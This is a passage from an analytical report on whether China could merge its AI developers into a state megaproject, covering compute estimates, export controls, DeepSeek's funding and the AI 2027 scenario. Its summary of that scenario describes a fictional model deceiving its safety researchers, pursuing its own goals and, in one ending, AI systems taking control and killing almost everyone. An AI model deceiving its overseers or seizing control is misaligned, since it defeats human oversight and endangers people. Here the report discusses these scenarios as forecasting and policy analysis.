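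The best chips that Chinese developers use are often outside the country, in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere that rent out computing. ChinaTalk estimated this rented capacity at about 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than any other source. It doubted that the capacity was useful for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That delay would be a problem for a cluster split between China and Malaysia, but a developer can train a model entirely inside a Malaysian data centre and send only the trained model back. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that Chinese frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which developers reached through partners abroad.

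An American rule limiting this access came into force on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

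Nobody knows yet how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. If it works, it will hurt Chinese developers and make them more dependent on Beijing. The government already works with SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to allocate advanced production, according to Graylin and colleagues. A company that rents Blackwells in Malaysia can ignore that process until it loses access to them and has to wait for Huawei's chips.

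### What a requisition could produce

Requisitioning all the AI computing capacity inside China could give a Beijing project roughly 2.6 million H100e. This estimate starts from the official capacity figure of 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. Trivium equates Inner Mongolia's 277 exaflops with Colossus 1, an American data centre that Epoch AI rates at 280,000 H100e, so one exaflops is worth about 1,000 H100e. The other available figures agree fairly well. In April ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100e in the country, and Huawei's production for 2026 would bring that close to 2.7 million. Including the million or so H100e overseas, China's total is around 3.6 million.

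The Chinese government can order a data centre in Inner Mongolia to hand over its machines, but not one in Malaysia. It would also want to leave companies enough chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly in 2025 between research and serving users. If Chinese companies do the same, the state could take about half of the computing power in China and leave existing services running.

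The loss from combining the chips is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody has published a test with so many kinds of chip in so many places. Suppose that half of the capacity survives. The effective pool is then

2.6 million × 0.5 × 0.5 = 650,000 H100e.

The largest American cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.475 million H100 equivalents in late November, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese pool would be about 44 percent as large.

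| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing inside China (H100e) | 1.3 million | 2.6 million | 3.9 million |
| Share the state takes | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share left after combining it | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Effective pool (H100e) | 0.1 million | 0.65 million | 2.0 million |
| Compared with Colossus 2 | 7% | 44% | 139% |

The low figure for computing allows for the possibility that officials are counting simpler, 8-bit calculations, which would make an exaflops worth only half as much. The high figure adds Huawei's 2026 output to the top of ChinaTalk's range for each source inside the country. The percentages in the next two rows are guesses. The state would take as little as 25 percent if companies and provinces resisted strongly, and taking 75 percent would mean shutting down services that millions of people use. All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the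 true result is probably well inside the range.

The size of Colossus 2 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the same is true of computing, the middle estimate could be from 31 to 62 percent of Colossus 2.

Comparing the pool with a single cluster in some ways favors China, since OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e across several sites at the end of 2025. But Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as its owner, so its full capacity may not be available for any one training run either.

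Requisition could still let a Beijing project train a larger model within China than any Chinese company can today. The biggest Chinese data centre in Epoch's list, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, has 130,000 H100e, and the middle estimate is five times that.

The state could take over only the largest sites, which would be less disruptive than gathering chips from across the country. Zhangbei, Horinger and a data centre in Ulanqab have a combined capacity of 334,000 H100e, or 23 percent of Colossus 2 before any losses. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the Ulanqab site at 123,000 H100e. All three sites are in the same part of northern China, and at least two use Huawei's chips.

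The other option is to wait for new chips and send them all to one place. Excluding the 750,000 chips with slower memory, Huawei's production for 2026 comes to about 500,000 H100e, a third of Colossus 2. The chips would be only two kinds, the Ascend 910C and a version of the newer 950, and would need no long-distance connections. They would use about 1,000 megawatts of electricity at Horinger's rate, but China is good at supplying power. This would be the most practical design for a Beijing project, but for a year Alibaba, ByteDance and the state telecom companies would get hardly any of Huawei's best chips.

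Whichever method the state chose, it would have to keep adding chips. Epoch finds that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. China's official capacity grew by 146 percent in the year to September 2026, or doubled about every nine months. If both rates continued, a pool that took a constant share of Chinese computing would slowly fall further behind the largest data centre.

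### The five tests

The network comes closest to meeting the test of a decision by the top leadership, which adopted it as national infrastructure in April 2026. The National Data Group also has Ding's public support. In both cases, however, the decision was to provide computing and data to the whole economy.

The evidence on the chain of command is mixed. The NDRC plans the network, and state telecom companies would run most of it, which is more orderly than the AI megaproject. But the provinces have their own building plans, private companies own many of the best chips, and a different body supervises the National Data Group. None of them can yet order every data centre to work on the same model.

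The network pools access to chips but not the chips themselves, so it passes the third test only in a limited sense. It could make it easier for officials to requisition chips later, because the national platform already monitors computing across the country and they would know where the chips are.

The network fails the last two tests. Its planners want to spread AI through health care, transport and city government, and have set no target for a frontier model. Rival developers such as ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu are customers of the network, and cheap computing in Inner Mongolia helps them keep competing with each other.

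## Private developers under growing state control

Private companies have most of what a national project would need, including China's best models, the teams that train them and many of the best chips. The government has left these companies in private hands, but during 2026 it blocked the sale of one AI start-up to an American buyer and drafted limits on exporting the country's best models. These controls could be first steps towards a merger, or just the usual way a government treats an industry it considers important to national security.

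### Who builds the leading models

DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, used the fund's money to pay for all of DeepSeek's work until 2026. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao. Both can put AI into the shopping, office and video apps they already own. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are start-ups without such businesses, though Z.ai and its rival MiniMax have sold shares in Hong Kong.

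Other large companies have joined them. Tencent, which runs China's main messaging app, hired the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu as its chief AI scientist and released its Hy4 model in November 2026. Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi now have models with nearly a trillion parameters or more, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The fullest record of who builds AI in China comes from the government. Since 2023 developers have had to file generative models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 from two lists, one of models and the services built on them, and one of algorithms for generating text, images, audio and video. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar total for the same month,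 with 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations.

Qian found that private companies had led in both developing and deploying models every year since 2023. Among state companies, the computer maker Inspur had filed seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities and public institutes mostly built specialised tools, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers.

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an earlier study of the same registry, found that organisations with ties to the state had registered about 22 percent of 3,739 tools by April 2025. It counted a company as having state ties if a state investment fund held any of its shares, a broad definition that would now include DeepSeek.

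A company's number of filings is a poor guide to its capability. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries in Trivium's count, while DeepSeek had three. Some local governments pay companies to register models, and one Shanghai district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The registry also leaves out military research and anything a company uses only internally, so it could not reveal a secret state project. It is still good evidence that the commercial market is private and crowded.

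Qian also concluded that most leading developers were focusing on products they could sell rather than racing to build the most capable model. The registry is weaker evidence for this, because a developer usually files a family of models only once, and most of the race consists of upgrades within a family. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share an entry.

### Who is paying for DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang. Commercial investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang controls, and they have no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026). The national AI fund supplied only about 2 percent of the money, but it invested in DeepSeek directly, received voting rights and can sell at any time.

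DeepSeek raised about $16 billion in October. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Company records published in November listed many of the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
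|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) |
| Value of the company | $52 billion to $59 billion | About $92 billion |
| Largest outside investors | Tencent (10 billion yuan), the battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent affiliates and CATL-backed funds (about 9.6% of the round each) |
| State-linked investors | National AI fund (about 1 billion yuan) | China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities (about 7.7% each), China Telecom |
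| Outside investors with votes | National AI fund only | Not disclosed |

The October investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. They include China Mobile, which paid roughly 8 billion yuan for about 1.3 percent of the company. Liang controlled about 84 percent after the June round, so the state-linked shareholders hold far too little to outvote him.

The state fund's vote in DeepSeek probably matters more because it gives officials a regular view of the company's plans than because it gives them influence. Beijing already had much stronger means of influencing a company than a small shareholding. Ciw.news, by contrast, treats the vote as a sign that anyone doing business with DeepSeek is now dealing with both Liang and Beijing.

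DeepSeek's two funding rounds total more than a quarter of the annual budget of a project funded at the Manhattan Project's rate. The leading private developers can evidently raise very large sums, so a shortage of money would be a weak reason to merge them. Liang already has the goal that a Beijing project would have. In May he repeatedly told investors that he was committed to AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

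### From travel limits to export controls

The first controls were on people and chips. Semafor's *China tightens rules on outbound investment* says Beijing is reportedly restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for nuclear scientists. These limits are known only from press reports. The pressure to use domestic chips comes partly from formal rules, but those apply to data centres, and no public order specifies which chips a private company must train on. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). DeepSeek may have been responding to official pressure, to the shortage of Nvidia chips or to both.

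Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users), moved from China to Singapore in June 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Chinese officials began to investigate almost at once. In March 2026 they barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the NDRC issued a formal order to undo the purchase, in a one-line statement quoted by Crellin (2026) in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

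The NDRC relied on security review rules for foreign investment that took effect in 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) considers this probably the first publicly reported use of those rules to block a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any legal entity. Officials seem to have cared more about where the founders and technology came from than about where the company was registered.

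The government's order kept Manus out of American hands but did not lead to a state takeover. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that by October Manus had raised more than $500 million as an independent company and was reopening its Beijing office.

In early June the authorities issued new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese technology, data or investors. Over the next few weeks the Ministry of Commerce met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried in July. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund AI start-ups and of treating theft or leaks of AI technology as an offence under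 the national security law.

These discussions are known from three anonymous sources, who did not know whether any restrictions would follow. Later that month Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open model, apparently without close official scrutiny, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control list. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The bans would cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of national data, and AI able to write malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure.

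Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, such as its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or its source code, if the model met any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it had at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or usage.

The first condition would not yet cover any Chinese model. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold, according to ChinaTalk. The second would cover four existing Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and would soon cover more. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The third could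 cover almost any leading Chinese model, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

The exemptions are also broad. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models over the internet, and technology that is already public would be exempt. New open models would qualify for "automatic licensing", which means approval as soon as a company files, according to Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the licensing will be just extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* favours the second answer, because Beijing could later make the automatic licence harder to get. The draft would give officials this power, but nobody yet knows how they would use it.

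A requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately. It covers any deal that would give a foreigner control of them, so the government will learn of another sale like that of Manus before it happens. The bans and licences were still only a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

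Some developers changed their products before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models and that Alibaba had released its newest flagship model but withheld the weights. The draft rules may not fully explain these changes. Z.ai was already carrying out security reviews in August, and Tencent's Yao said publicly that such models would soon be able to do real harm. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to stop giving its best model away.

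Beijing could have imposed these controls without planning to merge the developers. It may have been copying the United States, which in June had temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models. But whatever their purpose, the controls would make a later merger easier, because they keep companies and researchers in China and let officials see who holds which technology.

### The levers that could force a merger

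Licensing is the state's most familiar way to put pressure on developers. Qian estimates that the internet regulator normally takes two to five months to approve a newly developed model. It could easily take longer with a company that refused to cooperate, and even a five-month delay would hurt a company badly in this market. But a licence controls only what a company offers to the public, so a developer that was refused one could keep training models.

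The government's role in allocating advanced chips would give it more control over training itself. Officials could grant one developer priority access, and the others would then have a reason to join it.

Shareholdings and Party committees mainly give the state information. The state's stakes in DeepSeek are too small for it to command Liang, although a larger stake or a special share could change that. Chinese law also requires private companies to have an internal Party organisation. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that this lets the state see directly what AI companies are building, and perhaps increasingly influence it. Before a merger, this access would be most useful for identifying the few dozen people a project could not do without.

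The security law and limits on leaving the country would help the state keep AI researchers. If leaking AI technology became a national security offence, researchers would have to be much more careful about what they told foreign colleagues. Exit bans would stop them from taking jobs abroad, but neither measure would make a reluctant researcher do good work.

In July ChinaTalk imagined how the state's means of control might work together if the government reserved a powerful hacking model built by Z.ai for its own use. Officials "persuade" other developers to give Z.ai their computing capacity in China and Southeast Asia. Z.ai researchers on government work hand in their passports, but the company still looks ordinary to outsiders.

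Three of the newsletter's writers put the chance of this scenario at 10, 15 and 20 percent, assuming a Chinese company builds such a model. A fourth, Irene Zhang, put it at 45 percent and thought it the most likely outcome. She argued that China has a long history of secret strategic projects and that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory. She also expected the government to absorb part of an existing company, because China has too few star researchers to staff a secret laboratory from scratch.

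### How fast the state could act

China's leaders have moved quickly against private technology companies before. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment in AI and minimal regulation. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores within days of its New York listing. Later that month the government banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which Trivium China says decimated the industry.

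No court or legislature is likely to stop the leadership from treating AI developers as it treated Ant and Didi. The developers' founders remember what happened to those companies, so a private warning might be enough to make them comply.

Merging rival AI developers would take more than the power to block what they do. Even the Manus order, which took four months, only undid a deal. In a merger, rival teams would have to agree on a model design, share their software and accept one technical leader.

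The state might not need to rely on force. Liang wants to build AGI, cares less about short-term profit and works in a country short of chips. If Beijing offered him most of China's computing power and let him choose his team, he might accept. A willing founder would solve much of the motivation problem, at least at the company chosen to lead.

Supporters of a merger could also point to duplication, but closing the duplicates would free few good chips. In April 2025, 971 of the registered tools were described by their developers as "large models". Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had complained in 2023 that China did not need even 100. Trivium suspects that most of the 971 are lightly modified copies of other companies' models. Substantial savings would have to come from merging the handful of developers that are doing well.

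### What a merger could destroy

Those developers compete hard for staff. Luo Fuli, who helped build DeepSeek's V3, left to run Xiaomi's AI division, and Guo Daya went to ByteDance for much higher pay. According to ciw.news, DeepSeek raised money in June mainly to keep its researchers. Without outside investors, the shares it wanted to offer them had no agreed price. A state project could pay high salaries, but it would struggle to match shares in a company whose value rose by more than half between June and October.

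The developers also respond quickly to each other. Qian found that unusually many new models appeared in the registry about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Since approval takes two to five months, many companies must have submitted their models within one to four months of R1. Some models may have been ready already, and local rewards may have encouraged other submissions, but the timing fits a rush to catch up. A single national project would still have American rivals, but it would no longer lose customers or staff to a better team in China.

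A merger would also pool less new knowledge than it might in the United States, because most leading Chinese developers have published their models' weights and designs, which rivals can already study. A merged team would still gain from sharing training data and code, which the developers keep private. But the country could lose the open releases that have won Chinese models users around the world.

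One of ChinaTalk's writers argues that the earlier campaign taught Xi that he cannot rely on the state to produce the breakthroughs China needs to keep up in AI. Another thinks the Party would doubt that it could improve on what private companies have achieved without its involvement. Both are guesses about what China's leaders think, but the government's decision to leave Manus independent is consistent with them.

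A merger would do more harm the longer the project lasted. In a six-month sprint, a team could use its existing methods and staff, and the extra chips might outweigh the damage to morale. Over several years, the project would have to recruit new people and choose between new ideas without a market to test them. A forced merger therefore makes most sense if China's leaders believe the decisive period will be short. If they expect a long race, they would do better to give one company extra chips and let the others keep competing.

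### The five tests

There is no public evidence that the top leadership has decided to merge the developers. The Manus order and the export draft came from government departments, and both restrict what leaves the country.

Control is also divided among several state bodies. The internet regulator runs the registry, the NDRC stopped the Manus sale, the commerce and science ministries wrote the export draft, and the national AI fund holds the vote at DeepSeek. They can cooperate, as the NDRC and the commerce ministry did at the meetings with developers, but none decides what the companies train.

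China's AI sector does not meet the test of pooled resources, because chips and researchers have stayed with individual companies. The state has invested in DeepSeek, but only as a minority investor, and DeepSeek is one of several competing developers.

DeepSeek and Moonshot come closer than any state programme to meeting the test of aiming for the frontier of general AI. Both companies' founders have spoken publicly about building AGI, and their models are among the best in China. But the founders chose this goal themselves, and the state has not assigned it to them.

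China's private AI developers have become more subordinate to the state but remain separate companies. They now have to register exports of their most advanced technology, and some have weakened or withheld models before any rule required it. They still hire each other's researchers and compete for the same customers.

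## The AI 2027 scenario of a merged Chinese effort

No Chinese programme has merged the country's leading AI developers, so the most detailed published account of a merger is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards, much of it month by month. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario in April 2025.

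*AI 2027* is a forecast in story form, developed by starting from the present, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and discarding many drafts until one seemed plausible. It warns that much of it is guesswork. Because the story follows a single path, it can't show how likely a Chinese merger is, but it gives dates and numbers that readers can check.

### How the companies merge

In AI 2027, two fictional companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, are the leading American and Chinese AI developers. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader has so far preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies. Hawks in the Party, rather than any single shock, persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race towards AGI, and DeepCent has too few chips to catch up without the state's help.

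In AI 2027, China's General Secretary begins to nationalise AI research, and the merger takes about a year. At first the companies only have to share ideas while they finish their own work. By the end of 2026 they are exchanging model weights and dividing tasks, so that one data centre might train a new model while another runs experiments. Eventually all the best researchers work in a collective that DeepCent leads.

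The collective's main site is a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, on China's east coast. It has a giant data centre, along with guarded offices and housing. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go there at first, and more than 90 percent by the end of 2026. Much of the remaining computing power runs services such as social media recommendations, or is in small clusters that are hard to combine.

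| | Mid-2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Chinese AI compute that DeepCent's collective uses | Almost 50% | Not stated | About 75% |
| Share at Tianwan | Not stated | 40% (2 million H100e) | 60% (5 million H100e) |
| Distance behind OpenBrain | About 6 months | Not stated | 2 months |

In the scenario, China also steals an advanced American model in early 2027, so it's unclear how much of its catching up comes from the merger. Even with the merger and the stolen model, DeepCent's research in August moves at only half OpenBrain's pace.

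The fictional project would pass all five tests for a Beijing project. Its chain of command is the vaguest part, because AI 2027 never explains who would settle a dispute between DeepCent and researchers from a company it had absorbed.

### How the project affects American decisions

In the story, American officials first respond to DeepCent with cyberattacks, which do little damage because the Tianwan site has cut its outside connections. By August 2027 the White House has tightened export controls and wiretapped OpenBrain's staff. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

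The most important decision comes in the autumn, when OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model is deceiving them and pursuing its own goals. They want to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial, and their opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company executives and officials votes, and the story splits into two endings.

In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China's leader, now frightened himself, offers large concessions for a joint pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. AI systems eventually take control and kill almost everyone. In the other ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain's lead shrinks while it builds a safer model. Partly in response to the Chinese merger, the president consolidates American AI development too. To protect OpenBrain's lead, he uses the Defense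 Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to shut down five rival American AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

DeepCent gives the Americans more to lose by being cautious, but it doesn't determine what they choose, since both endings begin with the same Chinese project. China faces the same pressure in the second ending. Its leadership suspects that DeepCent's model has similar faults but is afraid to fall further behind, so it orders the company to use a quick fix that nobody has properly tested.

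A merger also gives an enemy one main target. In AI 2027, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25 percent in late 2027 and 40 percent by February 2028.

The American argument for racing may not depend on China merging its developers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party when Chinese developers were still competing with each other. A merger would matter more if it brought China close enough that even a short American pause would let it take the lead.

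### What had happened by the end of 2026

AI 2027 was roughly right about China's computing power and its distance from the frontier, but there is no public sign of the political steps it described toward a merged Chinese effort.

| Step in the scenario | Due | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China has 3 million H100e | Mid-2026 | Somewhat too high: about 1.8 million in April and 2.6 million in September |
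| Best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Right: British government testers put the gap at four to seven months in the summer |
| Leader commits fully to a race for AGI | Mid-2026 | No public decision |
| Companies have to share their research | Mid-2026 | No known order, though many developers publish their designs |
| One collective uses almost half of China's AI compute | Mid-2026 | No: companies, cities and state operators hold the chips separately |
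| A single zone has power for the world's largest cluster | 2026 | No known example: the largest Chinese site on Epoch AI's list is at Zhangbei, with 130,000 H100e |
| Companies share weights and divide up tasks | End of 2026 | No: they still compete for staff and customers |

The evidence on the central zone is weaker than the rest, because a site that had electricity but few chips might not appear on Epoch's list. The evidence against a merger is much stronger. In June, when the scenario's companies were about to start pooling their work, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department to become a "driving force" in AGI. Zhipu (Z.ai) planned to use the proceeds of a share listing for its own AGI effort.

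The state did tighten its control over developers in 2026, but it left them as rivals. They stayed about as close to the American leader as the scenario predicted, even without a central project, which also weakens the case for the fictional merger.

The missing steps might only be late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable AI progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July. The scenario placed the decision in Beijing about 15 months after the scenario's publication. At the estimated rates, the decision would come 20 to 23 months after publication, between December 2026 and March 2027.

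That excuse became harder to accept in the autumn. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. It also forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If fast American progress were enough to trigger a merger, Beijing should have been close to acting. But China's leaders may not have known how fast Anthropic was moving, and a few weeks is little time for a public response.

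### How Chinese readers received it

Chinese reactions to the scenario could in principle give an early hint of official thinking. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine items from the first few days after publication: one article in the mainstream outlets Sina Finance and The Paper, a forum discussion, two videos and five blog posts. Many left out China, DeepCent and the race with the United States. The mainstream article reprinted the scenario's timeline without any of the Chinese events.

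Most items had few readers. The only full Chinese translation the study found had 105 views. The exception was a discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, with more than 155,000 views. Many commenters there objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist, and some dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. On Tencent News, a blogger joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule.

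The scenario's website remained accessible in China, even though the story includes a coup against the Party. The study suggests that censorship could signal whether the leadership has come to see AGI as a matter of national security. If it has, censors might block foreign forecasts more consistently, and official media might settle on a single message about AGI.

This is a sensible thing to watch, but the 2025 results are weak evidence about the leadership. The writers probably censored themselves, and the censors may have ignored the website because few people visited it. One reader of the study pointed out that China's leaders could be taking AGI seriously in private while the public showed no interest. Nine items from one week in April 2025 also can't show whether official thinking changed in 2026.

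### The assumptions behind the merger

The Chinese part of the story depends on the government changing its mind early, companies complying quickly and pooling resources bringing large gains. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* states some of this explicitly. It assumes that China starts to centralise its compute in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027, while American compute stays scattered. The group calls these assumptions conservative, meaning that they favour China, and says that relaxing any of them would widen the American lead.

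#### A change of mind

The scenario treats the leader's attitude as the main obstacle to a merger. Jamestown Foundation (2025) disputes this starting point, arguing that the Party was already pursuing AGI. It cites Xi Jinping's call to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. If Jamestown is right, the leadership would have wanted AGI for well over a year without merging any developers, so wanting AGI would not be enough to produce a merger.

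#### Quick obedience

The companies in the scenario hardly resist. Some refuse to contribute all of their chips, but no founder objects and no team breaks up. AI 2027 says that in the United States, taking rivals' data centres would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. The Party faces much weaker legal obstacles, but a year is still very fast for a merger. China's atomic bomb programme took almost eight years to get a single chain of command, and Huawei's role in the chip industry has caused resentment even though chipmakers badly needed a coordinator.

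The researchers' cooperation is just as doubtful. *Why America Wins* warns that if a government isolated AI researchers on a secure military base and banned their phones, many would quit. DeepCent's researchers move into guarded housing beside a nuclear plant, but the story mentions no resignations.

#### Gains from pooling

The strongest argument for the merger is that pooling chips would bring a Chinese project much closer to the leading American company. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world total, against about 15 percent for Google. If China put two-thirds of its share into one project, that project would have 10 percent of the world total. The leading American company, with 15 to 20 percent by then, would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

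The group expects much less from pooling researchers than from pooling chips, which makes chips the main reason to merge. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in top research talent would speed up progress only by a factor of 25, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

Using different kinds of chips together would reduce the gain from merging. In AI 2027, China's chips are of lower quality and hard to connect, but AI agents solve most of the problem within a month or two. By early 2027 the Chinese project uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. That could happen if AI is already very good at this kind of engineering, but a project that began with today's tools might lose half of its capacity.

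AI 2027 also assumes that the merged Chinese team would keep improving at least as fast as before, even though the merger ends competition between developers. RAND expected in June 2025 that China would remain at least a close second, partly because its developers competed with each other.

### Later revisions

The group's later work makes a Chinese project look weaker in some ways. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, compared with five times in the earlier estimate, and that its advantage was growing. If the two countries still have 90 percent of the world's compute between them, China's share falls to about 8 percent, and a merged project with two-thirds of that would have 5.5 percent. An American leader with 15 to 20 percent would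 then have roughly three to four times as much as the merged project. Losing half the Chinese capacity to mixed chips would double that ratio.

China's prospects also depend on when the takeoff happens. *Why America Wins* expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if export controls stayed weak, and not until the late 2030s if the United States enforced them strictly. A takeoff in the 2030s would therefore leave China in a strong position, while one in 2027, as the group now expects, would come before Chinese chipmakers were ready. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, which could offset part of its chip shortage.

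In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, companies make all AI research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the frontier. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. A secret Chinese project with one dominant developer would be almost the opposite of what the group now recommends.

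## The American proposal for a Manhattan Project and the risk of provoking a Chinese one

The best-known official proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI is American, whereas in *AI 2027* China merges its AI developers first and the United States follows. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, makes 32 recommendations and lists this one first among its ten priorities.

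The commission asked Congress to give the government money and broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to have the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. Suppliers have to fill orders with this rating before any others. China's leaders did something similar in 1961, when they told factories to fill the nuclear ministry's orders first.

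Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the contracts the commission proposed could go to several competing companies. The commission did not suggest merging the companies or choosing one to lead, and it did not name a budget or a director.

### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the 793-page report on the day it came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations.

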